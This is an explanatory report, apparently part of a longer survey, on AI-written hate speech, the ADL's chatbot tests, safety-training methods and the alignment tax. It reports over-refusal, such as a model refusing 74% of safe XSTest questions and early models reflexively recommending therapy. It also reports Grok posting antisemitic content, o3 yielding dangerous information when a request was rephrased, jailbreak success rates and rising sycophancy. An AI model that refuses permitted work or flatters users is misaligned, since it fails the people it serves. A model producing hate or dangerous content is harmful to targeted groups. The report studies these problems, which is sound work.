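*SoftHateBench* provides better evidence than HateBench that models can write hate that is hard to detect. Annotators could tell generated posts from real soft hate only 57.1% of the time, not much better than chance. But the study didn't compare weaker and stronger models as writers, so it can't show whether the problem grows with capability.

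A similar pattern appears in persuasive writing more generally. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* that overt persuasion written by models can be easier to detect than human writing, while subtle persuasion written by models is consistently harder to detect.

### The Anti-Defamation League's tests

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American organisation that was founded in 1913 to fight antisemitism and also opposes extremism and other bigotry. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) announced its first AI Index. Between August and October 2025, ADL researchers acted like ordinary users in more than 25,000 chats with six models. The researchers asked survey questions, held longer conversations, and asked the models to summarise documents and interpret images.

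In one test, models were asked to summarize an article denying the Holocaust and provide talking points to support it. They earned more points for refusing and explaining why than for complying, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. Out of 100, Claude scored 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

These scores measure how well a model recognises and challenges hate, not how damaging any hate speech it wrote would be. They also don't closely follow general capability. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all ran on leading models at the time, but their scores differed widely.

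On average, the models did worst at summarising documents. Some supplied arguments for hateful theories without a warning or counterargument. Users normally want a faithful summary, so the skill that makes a model useful for office work can also make it repeat propaganda.

The ADL's definitions are disputed. The Index has separate categories for "anti-Jewish" bias, "anti-Zionist" bias and extremism. The Institute for Middle East Understanding, a pro-Palestinian advocacy organisation, accuses the ADL of deliberately conflating opposition to a Jewish state with hatred of Jews, citing ADL chief executive Jonathan Greenblatt's statement that "anti-Zionism is antisemitism." In a separate report on antisemitic incidents, the ADL says it is careful not to conflate general criticism of Israel with antisemitism, but Fortune's *Campus antisemitism really was that bad and it peaked in 2024* (2026) notes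 grey areas.

This matters for the overall scores because a model that presents anti-Zionism as a legitimate political position could lose points under the ADL's approach for an answer that a critic of the ADL would consider proper. The objection applies much less to the results on Holocaust denial and claims of Jewish control of the media, which were the topics the models generally handled best.

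### Newer models and keyword scores

*The Safety Divide*, a study the ADL published in December 2025, tested 17 open-weight models on ten prompts, sending each prompt to each model ten times. It combined each model's rates of refusal, evasion and harmful content into a "guardrail score". The prompts covered weapons as well as antisemitism, so the score doesn't purely measure hate speech. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 lowest, with 57. The models produced harmful content in 14% of responses to a request for Holocaust denial, and none of them refused a prompt about an antisemitic trope of global conspiracy.

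For comparison, the ADL also tested two OpenAI models whose parameters are not public. GPT-4o scored 94 and the newer GPT-5 scored 75. GPT-5 refused less often, and the ADL recorded harmful content in 26% of its responses, compared with none of GPT-4o's.

This is weak evidence that a more capable model was more harmful, because of how the responses were scored. The ADL detected harmful content partly by searching for words such as "racist" and "weapon". A reply that explains why a stereotype is racist could match, while a bare refusal would not. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to give partial or high-level answers where GPT-4o would refuse, and the ADL says the lower score may not mean poorer responses. Its researchers also reviewed answers by hand, but acknowledge that some may still have been misclassified.

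The opposite problem affected gpt-oss-20b, which scored 99 largely by refusing nearly everything. The ADL left it out of most of its results.

Microsoft's Phi models responded differently to the same prompt. The smallest, with 3.8 billion parameters, wrote off-topic nonsense. A 14-billion-parameter version was more coherent but repeated the stereotypes in the prompt. The later Phi-4 sometimes refused and sometimes suggested a more ethical approach. In this example, greater skill first made the harmful answer more usable, and later training changed how the model used that skill. The ADL offers this only as tentative evidence, and one prompt can't establish a general pattern.

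### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and linked antisemitic phrases to a traditionally Jewish surname, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts*. Grok posted publicly on the social network X, so its replies reached people who had not asked it anything.

xAI later attributed the posts to a change in the code around the model, not in the model itself. For about 16 hours, this change had given Grok outdated instructions, which told it among other things not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reply like a human. According to xAI, the instructions made Grok echo extremist views in the posts it was answering.

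If this account is right, the instructions made the model more likely to write hate during those hours, but no better at it. They had this effect only because the model already had the ability and its training to refuse was too weak to withstand them. The ADL began testing for its Index the following month, and Grok still came last, so removing the faulty instructions evidently did not make it good at challenging antisemitism. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (2026) notes that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had directed Grok to give "anti-woke" and "politically incorrect" answers.

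A developer's choices can therefore outweigh a gain in capability. This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that leading models differ much more in how readily they promote conspiracy theories than in how well they can do it.

### Using models against hate

Better language skills also help with moderation. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 86.6% of the original HateBench samples, the same as TweetHate, the best specialised detector in the study. General-purpose models caught more soft hate than the older classifiers did.

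A general-purpose model can also follow a written definition. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, gave eight open-weight models a definition to apply as a moderation policy, and found that a prompt guiding the models through the reasoning improved all eight. A platform that disagrees with the ADL's definition could use another without training a new detector, although it would still have to decide which definition is right. Wei and colleagues improved how well models detected implicit hate by telling them about the six ways of coding it.

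Fewer false alarms would help the people that moderation is supposed to protect. In the HateBench rerun, Perspective flagged 595 samples about gay people, of which 508 were harmless. Most of the misclassified samples contained the word "gay", which has a long history as an insult online. The original study found no such pattern, and Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to the cut-off scores they chose. But a platform also has to choose a cut-off, and a bad choice could silence people talking about themselves.

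Models can also write *counter-speech*, replies that challenge a hateful post. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) used GPT-5 to write such replies with eight strategies. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) tested a model as a writing assistant by having ten people write replies with and without its help. The participants came from the researchers' own networks. They did the tasks in a fixed order, so practice could explain a difference between the two sets of replies. The study can show whether the tool is usable, but it is too small to show whether the tool reduces hate.

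The evidence for debunking is stronger. Experiments by Costello and colleagues showed that a model can talk people out of a conspiracy theory about as well as into one. Many antisemitic beliefs are also conspiracy theories, for example about banks or the media, and a model can answer them with the same kind of facts. But someone who stops believing a claim about a group can still dislike the group.

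### What happens to readers

Researchers know very little about how model-written hate affects the people who read it. HateBench and its rerun tested detectors, and the ADL scored models' answers. *SoftHateBench* asked human annotators to judge the texts, but not to report whether their own attitudes had changed. None of these studies measured distress among members of a targeted group or hostility among their neighbours.

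Capability could matter more for some of these effects than for others. Someone who receives hundreds of abusive messages may suffer mainly from their number, and a weak model can write that many. A false rumour meant to turn neighbours against a family has to be believable, so a stronger model could make it more damaging. The experiments on conspiracy theories make this plausible, but their participants discussed theories they already had some doubts about, which is different from coming to hate their neighbours.

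Shen and colleagues cite ADL survey figures showing that 33% of adults experienced hate and harassment in 2023, up from 23% in 2022. ChatGPT became widely available during this period, but the figures don't show how much of the abuse models wrote.

A direct test would show people comparable posts written by humans, a weaker model and a stronger one, and then measure their attitudes towards the group the posts attack. Measuring the effect on targets is harder, because it would expose people to abuse designed to hurt them. The HateBench researchers labelled every sample themselves so that no outside participants had to read them.

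## How are models trained to be harmless, and what does it cost?

In the tests of phishing, medical advice and hate speech, how readily a model helped depended heavily on how its developer had trained it. Developers have changed that training several times since 2022, largely because earlier methods produced models that refused too often or judged requests by their wording.

An ambiguous request helps to show the differences. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical instructor who wants a cybersecurity assignment in which students attack a simple website hosted by the course. The assignment is legitimate, but someone might reuse the attack code against a real website, and the model can't check that the person asking is an instructor.

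### Separate ratings for help and harm

The basic method comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They paid crowdworkers to talk to language models and compare two replies at each step. In some conversations the workers asked for ordinary help and picked the better reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful replies, such as a plan for a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* one so that training could steer the model away from it.

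These two sets of ratings conflict because raters usually mark a refusal down when they want help but prefer it when they are looking for harm. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture worked better, and larger reward models were better at handling both kinds of rating at once.

The language model then learns to maximise

$$\text{reward} = r - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{trained model} \parallel \text{starting model})$$

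Here *r* is the reward model's score, and the second term is the penalty for drift. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become since training began. The constant λ sets how heavily drift is penalized. Bai and colleagues used a λ of only 0.001, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically under 0.1 points. A lead of 0.1 points corresponds to a rater preferring the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time, so the penalty had little effect, and the team suspected they could have dropped it.

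With such a weak penalty, small majorities have large effects. Suppose ten raters compare a working version of the instructor's assignment with a refusal. Seven want help and choose the assignment, while three are looking for harm and choose the refusal. The scores that best fit these choices put the assignment about 0.85 points ahead. Training then pushes the model to write the assignment almost every time, rather than 70% of the time. If seven raters had chosen the refusal instead, the model would almost always refuse.

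Many of Bai and colleagues' early models were too cautious, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team explains that refusing is easy to learn because the model only has to recognise a sensitive request, whereas helping well takes skill. The models also learned from the ratings what to avoid, but not how to reply well to a harmful request, for example by explaining the problem and trying to change the person's mind. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

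### Written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the human ratings of harm with a language model's judgements, guided by about ten written principles. They wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead of giving the evasive answers that crowdworkers had rewarded.

In the first of the method's two stages, a helpful-only model answers a request written to provoke a harmful answer. The researchers ask the model to criticise its answer against one principle and rewrite it, and they repeat this with other principles. In one example, the model recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and then advises against it. The researchers train a pretrained model on the finished rewrites.

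In the reinforcement learning stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices and from human ratings of helpfulness, and training then continues as before.

In the instructor's case, the model would ideally notice in its critique that the attack code works on almost any website, then tie the assignment to the practice site in its rewrite. But one of the standard critique prompts is an instruction to identify the ways in which the answer is harmful, which implies that there are some. The matching rewrite prompt is an instruction to remove all harmful content, and a model with poor judgement might remove the assignment too.

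Crowdworkers judged models trained this way to be less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human ratings of harm. This was early evidence that a better method can improve the trade-off. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the earlier raters had rewarded evasion. Part of the gain therefore came from a better definition of a good answer rather than from replacing human raters with a model.

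### Reasoning over a policy

*Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 reasoning models, teaches a model to consult a written policy while it reasons. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) outlines the procedure. The developer writes a detailed policy for each category of risk and attaches the relevant one to each training request. A reasoning model works through the policy and answers, and a second model, also given the policy, discards unsafe answers. The developer then deletes the policy from the request and trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model has to learn the policy because users' requests will not include it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing or complying correctly.

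Whether the model helps the instructor now depends on the rule. A model trained to refuse every request for attack code will refuse this one. If the rule makes an exception for practice websites, the model may comply in full, even for someone who only claims to run one.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI found this sort of weakness in o3. They asked it twice for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic material remotely. It answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording was blunter, so someone with harmful intent could have gotten the information just by rephrasing the question.

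### Grading the answer instead of the request

For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this all-or-nothing choice with *safe completions*. The model learns to answer fully, to give only the safe part of an answer, or to decline and suggest an alternative. During reinforcement learning, its reward is

$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

with both scores between 0 and 1. A serious breach of the policy gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness can come from doing what the user asked or from offering a useful alternative. For the instructor's request, the scores might look like this:

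| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack code that works on most websites | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A lesson plan built around flaws in the practice site, without reusable code | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The lesson plan receives by far the highest reward, though a method that rewarded only refusal would have counted it as a failure. But multiplying the scores can still favor giving up some safety for helpfulness. A version with some reusable code that scored 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety would receive a reward of 0.90, more than the lesson plan's. Whether this happens depends on how harshly the safety grader scores small breaches.

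The request still matters. Under OpenAI's policy, a model should consider whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, but it should also refuse when a user states a clear intention to hurt someone, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained with refusals and one with safe completions, on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on the others. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe answers scored slightly higher on harmless and ambiguous requests and more than one point higher on malicious ones.

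The gain on malicious requests is less impressive than it sounds, because adding some safety education to a bare refusal is enough to raise its score from 1 to 2. Ratings from human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy are more convincing. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

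Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so safe completions may explain only part of the difference. Counting refusals would not reveal this improvement and could even make it look like a decline, as probably happened with GPT-5 in the Anti-Defamation League's tests.

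### The alignment tax

None of this shows whether harmlessness training makes a model worse at unrelated work such as mathematics. Researchers call such a loss an *alignment tax*, or a *safety tax*. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it through the change in a model's reasoning score:

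$$\Delta = \text{score after safety training} - \text{score before}$$

If Δ is negative, its magnitude is the tax. This definition leaves open whether there is always a tax. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes there always is, because it defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that training language models to be helpful and harmless severely reduced the capabilities of their small models but did not reduce those of their larger ones. With 13 or 52 billion parameters, the trained models beat versions without this training on language tests that had no worked examples, and equalled them when the tests included examples. The training also improved the programming of models that had already specialised in code.

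This comparison can't isolate how harmlessness affects capability, because the same training also taught the models to follow instructions. A gain in following test instructions could have hidden a loss from learning to refuse. According to the 2025 survey, Lin and colleagues later found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tried, merging models recovered the most lost performance, but not all of it.

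### A large tax in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the most striking losses, in *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the training data had the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal. The other used examples from the SafeChain dataset, which contained long reasoning about the request.

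| Version of s1.1 | Average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals lowered the model's accuracy by 30.9 points. This erased the entire gain from reasoning training and left the model below the 40.8% its base model had scored. Training on the reasoned refusals lowered accuracy less, by 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions.

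Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards, but its size varied in their experiments. For every 10-point fall in harmful answers, the reasoning model s1.1 lost 5.2 points of accuracy when trained on short refusals and 2.4 when trained on reasoned ones. Another reasoning model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points on a science test after training on SafeChain, and its harmful answers rose by a point.

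The training also used only harmful questions, repeated five times, so nothing in it encouraged the model to keep reasoning at length about mathematics. A developer would normally mix in other tasks.

The source of the training text may matter as well. Training on SafeChain lowered the science test score of a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest the drop was small because a DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what the trained model would have written anyway. But the model's harmful answers also fell by only 8.6 points, so the drop may have been small partly because the training changed the model less.

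### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Narrow training can also make a model refuse too much. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. In one version, unsafe answers fell from 26.3% to 0.1% on three tests that cover much more than politics. But the model also refused 74% of the safe questions in *XSTest*, up from 2%, because it had largely learned to refuse anything that looked risky.

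Better examples reduced the damage. In a separate comparison, the researchers added harmless requests to the training data and varied who had written the answers. The model refused 15.2% of the *XSTest* questions when the answers came from an outside source, but only 5.2% when it had written them itself and an automated check had approved them. The self-written answers also led to a modest rise in unsafe answers. These results fit Huang's suggestion that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own writing.

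López-Ávila and colleagues also tried pairs of requests on the same political subject, one asking for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. In a less extreme version of the model, adding the legitimate requests to the training data cut refusals of similar requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also cut refusals of manipulative ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many people send each kind of request and how much harm each answer does.

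Making the model safe evidently did not require a 74% over-refusal rate. López-Ávila and colleagues cite an earlier method, ThinkSafe, that trained the same model on a broad range of harmful requests. The resulting model gave unsafe answers an average of 5.6% of the time on the same three general tests, and it refused only 1.2% of the safe questions. The two sets of tests may not match exactly, but small differences in testing can't explain a gap of more than 70 points in over-refusal.

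### Learning to recover from bad reasoning

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen et al., 2026), first released in October 2025 by researchers at Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM, shows that safety, helpfulness and mathematical skill can improve together. In its training method, RECAP, the researchers start the model's reasoning for it with a flawed passage. For a harmful request, they use several hundred words of reasoning in favour of helping, taken from a poorly safeguarded model. If the request is harmless, the passage comes from an overcautious model and leans towards refusal. The model being trained has to continue from that passage, and it earns a high reward only if its final answer is right.

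For the instructor's request, the reasoning might begin by treating any mention of an attack as forbidden. To earn the reward, the model would have to notice that the target is a practice website and help. If the request were to attack a real company, the reasoning might call the attack a routine test, and the model would have to reject that reasoning.

The training set held 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that look risky, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The researchers started about half of the safety examples with flawed reasoning and gave the model the rest in the usual way. When they started every harmful example with flawed reasoning, the model became less safe than it was with a mixture, because it didn't learn to begin its reasoning well by itself. Standard reinforcement learning used the same 5,000 examples without the flawed beginnings. The table gives results for a reasoning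 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test (higher is better) | Before training | Standard reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to direct harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on safe *XSTest* questions | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

RECAP avoided the over-refusal that standard training caused and made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. But standard training preserved mathematical skill almost as well, so the flawed reasoning was not the main reason the model kept that skill. The main reason was probably the 3,000 mathematics problems. In a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, neither method increased over-refusal on *XSTest*, and RECAP's main advantage was better resistance to attacks.

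Peng and colleagues also tested SafeChain, the dataset that had lowered s1.1's score by 7.1 points. Training on it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 1.6 points and raised the larger model's by 3.2. Both models had learned their reasoning from DeepSeek's, so these results fit the idea that training on familiar text does less damage. They also mean Huang's result for s1.1 is a poor guide to how the same data would affect another model.

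### Changing the order of the examples

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of a model's training examples. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. For each request, they compared the model's answer before this training with a safe answer and an unsafe one, and counted the example as easy if the model's answer was closer to the safe one. Training moved from easy to hard examples in three stages. After each stage, the current model became the new reference point from which DPO measures drift.

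Across three small models, this cut the average rate of harmful answers on requests unlike the training examples from 23.5% with ordinary DPO to 9.9%. Successful jailbreaks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, and over-refusal stayed near zero. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The paper's abstract describes this as preserving general capabilities, which is fair for Qwen3-8B but generous for the model that lost 3 points.

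| Model | Fall in harmful answers (points) | Fall in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| Yi-1.5, 9 billion parameters | 7.7 | 3.0 |

Qwen gained about 28 points of safety for each point of MMLU it lost, while Yi gained fewer than 3. Qwen also had the most room to improve, because ordinary DPO had left it much less safe than the other models. All these losses are relative to ordinary DPO, not to a model without safety training, so they measure only the additional capability lost by using the curriculum rather than the full alignment tax.

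The team also found that much of the public data for this kind of training was unsuitable. In PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the two datasets they used, an automated judge classified 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe. Raters had only picked the less harmful of two answers. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected for its 2022 work on helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge classified 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe. Raters looking for help had often rejected a refusal. Kumar and colleagues kept only 11.8% of the pairs. A model trained on the rest could become less helpful without becoming much safer, or learn to comply rather than refuse. Neither result would show that safety training necessarily makes models less helpful.

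### Cases instead of longer rules

Jin and colleagues blame some over-refusal on long lists of rules. When they gave three open-weight models detailed rules, all three became less helpful on safe questions, and the rules didn't reliably make them safer. One automated jailbreak succeeded against the smaller Llama 3 model 44% of the time without the rules, 78% with them, and 72% with a short instruction and example cases instead.

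Training on cases worked better than adding them to the request. The researchers' method, CADA, gives the model a few simple principles and some example cases to use when reasoning about harmful requests. The model receives a reward of −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasons, and 1 for refusing with reasons. Training Llama 3 on only 500 harmful requests cut the success rate of the same jailbreak from 44.4% to 20.4%. The model answered 89.1% of the safe *XSTest* questions, up from 88.0%, and its MMLU score hardly changed, going from 34.2% to 34.1%.

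That MMLU score is suspiciously low for Llama 3. Kumar and colleagues measured about 60% on a modified version of a model of the same size, and guessing would give 25%. A test that captures so little of a model's knowledge may not detect a loss. The score on school mathematics, which stayed at about 72%, is better evidence that the training did little harm.

The method also protected Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, much less, lowering the jailbreak's success rate only from 84.0% to 76.2%. Training that model to give the same short refusal to every harmful request lowered the rate to 51.4%, but made the model significantly less helpful on safe questions, which Jin and colleagues' method avoided.

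### Three goals at once

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The first trained the models to imitate refusals. The second added reasoning that justified each decision. The third, a preference method called ORPO, trained them on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model and method | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Safe *XSTest* questions refused |
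|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, imitation | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1, with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1, preferences | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2, imitation | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2, with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2, preferences | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3, imitation | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3, preferences | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Preference training beat imitation on both measures in all three models, so switching from imitation to preferences involved no trade-off. The choice between preferences and reasoning was harder. Gemma trained on preferences resisted nearly all the jailbreaks but refused almost a third of the safe questions, while Gemma trained with reasoning did roughly the opposite. Preference training also used a different, smaller set of examples, which may account for some of the differences in results.

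Nguyen and colleagues wanted a model to meet three further conditions. Its refusals should not depend on a few fragile parts of the network, making it refuse more should not reduce its skill, and engineers should be able to correct its behaviour with small edits. No method produced a model that met all three. When they adjusted the internal states of the imitation-trained Llama model to strengthen refusal, its accuracy on a set of MMLU questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and then to zero as they made the adjustment stronger. The same kind of adjustment left Gemma's accuracy stable.

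Three methods tested on three small models can't establish that the goals are incompatible, as their term "trilemma" implies. Gemma's stable accuracy is a reason to doubt that they are, because skill and refusal were evidently easier to separate in that model. The result is better evidence that a model with a low jailbreak rate may still be hard to correct.

### Is there a fixed exchange rate?

The evidence suggests that making a model more harmless does not reduce its capability by a fixed amount. The same model lost 31 points of accuracy when trained on one set of refusals and 7 when trained on another, and RECAP made models safer and slightly better at mathematics. The most promising remedies are to include useful tasks in the safety training, train on harmless requests alongside harmful ones, and use answers that resemble the model's own. Developers still face a trade-off once they have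 chosen a method, because applying it more strongly usually makes the model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

Most of these experiments used open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so they can't show how large the tax is in a leading model. Fable 5.1 provides a partial comparison. It refused none of Anthropic's benign test requests and complied with only about 5% of the harmful ones when testers reached it directly. A very capable model can therefore refuse harmful requests fairly reliably while rarely refusing benign ones, at least when the requests are clearly one or the other. These figures don't measure how much skill, if any, the model lost through safety training.

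No training method can entirely prevent a model from mishandling ambiguous requests. Suppose 100 people send the instructor's message word for word, and one of them plans to attack a real company. The model can't tell them apart, so it has to treat all 100 alike. If it refuses, it fails 99 instructors, and if it supplies reusable attack code, it helps one attacker. A safe completion can do better than either, because a lesson plan tied to the practice site gives the instructors most of what they need and the attacker very little. But this works only when the useful part of an answer can be separated from the dangerous part, which is impossible for a phishing email worded like a bank's fraud warning.

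## Do models become safer as they become more capable?

Every method in the previous section takes developer time and data, and most carry some risk of over-refusal. Much of that work would be unnecessary if models became harmless on their own as they got better at everything else. This idea is plausible because being harmless takes skill.

### The case for yes

A model has to understand a request before it can sensibly decide whether to refuse it. A weak model may refuse to explain how to kill weeds because it has learned to avoid the word "kill". It may also fail to connect a user's question about a neighbour's burglar alarm with an earlier one about when the neighbour goes on holiday. A stronger model should make both mistakes less often.

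A more capable model should also apply a written policy more accurately. This matters for methods such as deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons from a policy it has learned. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that larger reward models better handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which also suggests that capability can improve safety.

Developers who sell models to banks and hospitals also have a commercial reason to make their most capable models their safest. These buyers want capable models, but not ones that insult their customers or give dangerous advice.

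A more ambitious version is that greater intelligence makes an AI more moral. Ren and colleagues set out this argument to challenge it, in a list of "dubious" arguments that Dan Hendrycks wrote for their paper. The reasoning is that intelligence tends to go with cooperative behaviour among humans, and that cooperation is useful for almost any goal, so capable AI systems facing misinformation and aggression would form mutually beneficial alliances with humans. The list also includes the similar but narrower claims that a model that understands racism better will be easier to instruct not to be racist, and that a truly superintelligent system wouldn't fall for crude tricks.

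The claims about understanding are much stronger than the claim about morality. Humans share emotions and depend on one another from birth, so a correlation found in humans may not hold for a language model. The argument about alliances also works only while the AI system gains something from cooperating with people.

### Knowing and declining

Knowing that something is harmful is different from declining to do it. Ren and colleagues contrast *cognitive empathy*, which is understanding what another person feels, with *compassionate empathy*, which includes wanting to relieve their distress. A good con artist has very little compassionate empathy but plenty of cognitive empathy, and understanding what frightens a victim makes the fraud work better.

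For a language model, the case for yes therefore needs two steps. Greater capability has to make the model recognise more harmful requests, and recognition has to lead to refusal. Leaving aside requests that a model refuses by accident,

$$\text{share refused} = \text{share recognised} \times \text{share of recognised requests refused}$$

A weak model might recognise 60% of harmful requests and refuse 90% of those, or 54% overall. A stronger model might recognise 95% but refuse only half of those, or 47.5% overall. The stronger model would then refuse fewer harmful requests despite recognising more of them, because training had made it too eager to help.

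The commercial argument has a similar gap. Customers dislike dangerous advice, but they also dislike refusals and enjoy hearing that they are right. Ren and colleagues point out that optimising for what people choose can make products addictive or manipulative. A developer that follows its customers' preferences may make its models safer in some ways and less safe in others.

### Measuring the relation

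In 2024, Ren and colleagues devised a way to check whether safety scores rise with capability. They began with a table of 26 chat models' scores on the twelve capability benchmarks. Because the benchmarks use different scales, they standardised each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights for the combined score mentioned earlier, the one that varies most between models, come from *principal component analysis*. A model's capability score is the weighted sum

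$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij} \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

where $z_{ij}$ is model *i*'s standardised score on benchmark *j* and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight.

Here is an invented example with four models, two capability tests and two safety tests. When there are only two capability tests and their scores tend to agree, their weights are always equal, at about 0.71 each.

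| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | −1.15 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 50 | −1.50 | 65 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 0.87 | 80 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 1.78 | 90 | 40 |

Model A is worse than Model B at mathematics but better at reading, and its combined score is slightly higher. The order from most to least capable is D, C, A, B.

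The last step compares this order with the order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the ethics quiz the order is D, C, B, A. Models A and B are each one place from their capability rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8. On resistance to flattery the order is A, B, D, C. All four models are two places from their capability rank, so the squared differences add up to 16 and ρ is −0.6. In this example, the more capable models know more about ethics but also flatter more.

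### What rose and what fell

The real results look much like the invented ones. Ren and colleagues reversed the scale of some tests so that a higher score always means a safer model, and reported the correlations as percentages.

| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
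| Writing answers that people prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (three tests) | −87.5% to −81.1% |

More capable models were much better at identifying the moral considerations in a situation, but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. This supports the distinction between knowing what is harmful and declining to do it. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability while tests of behaviour often don't, but they warn that this should be checked for each test.

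The correlation was almost the same (−65.6%) among base models, which had not been through chat training, so the sycophancy may not come from human raters rewarding models for agreeing with them. Perhaps models that are better at predicting text are also better at predicting which answer the user favours.

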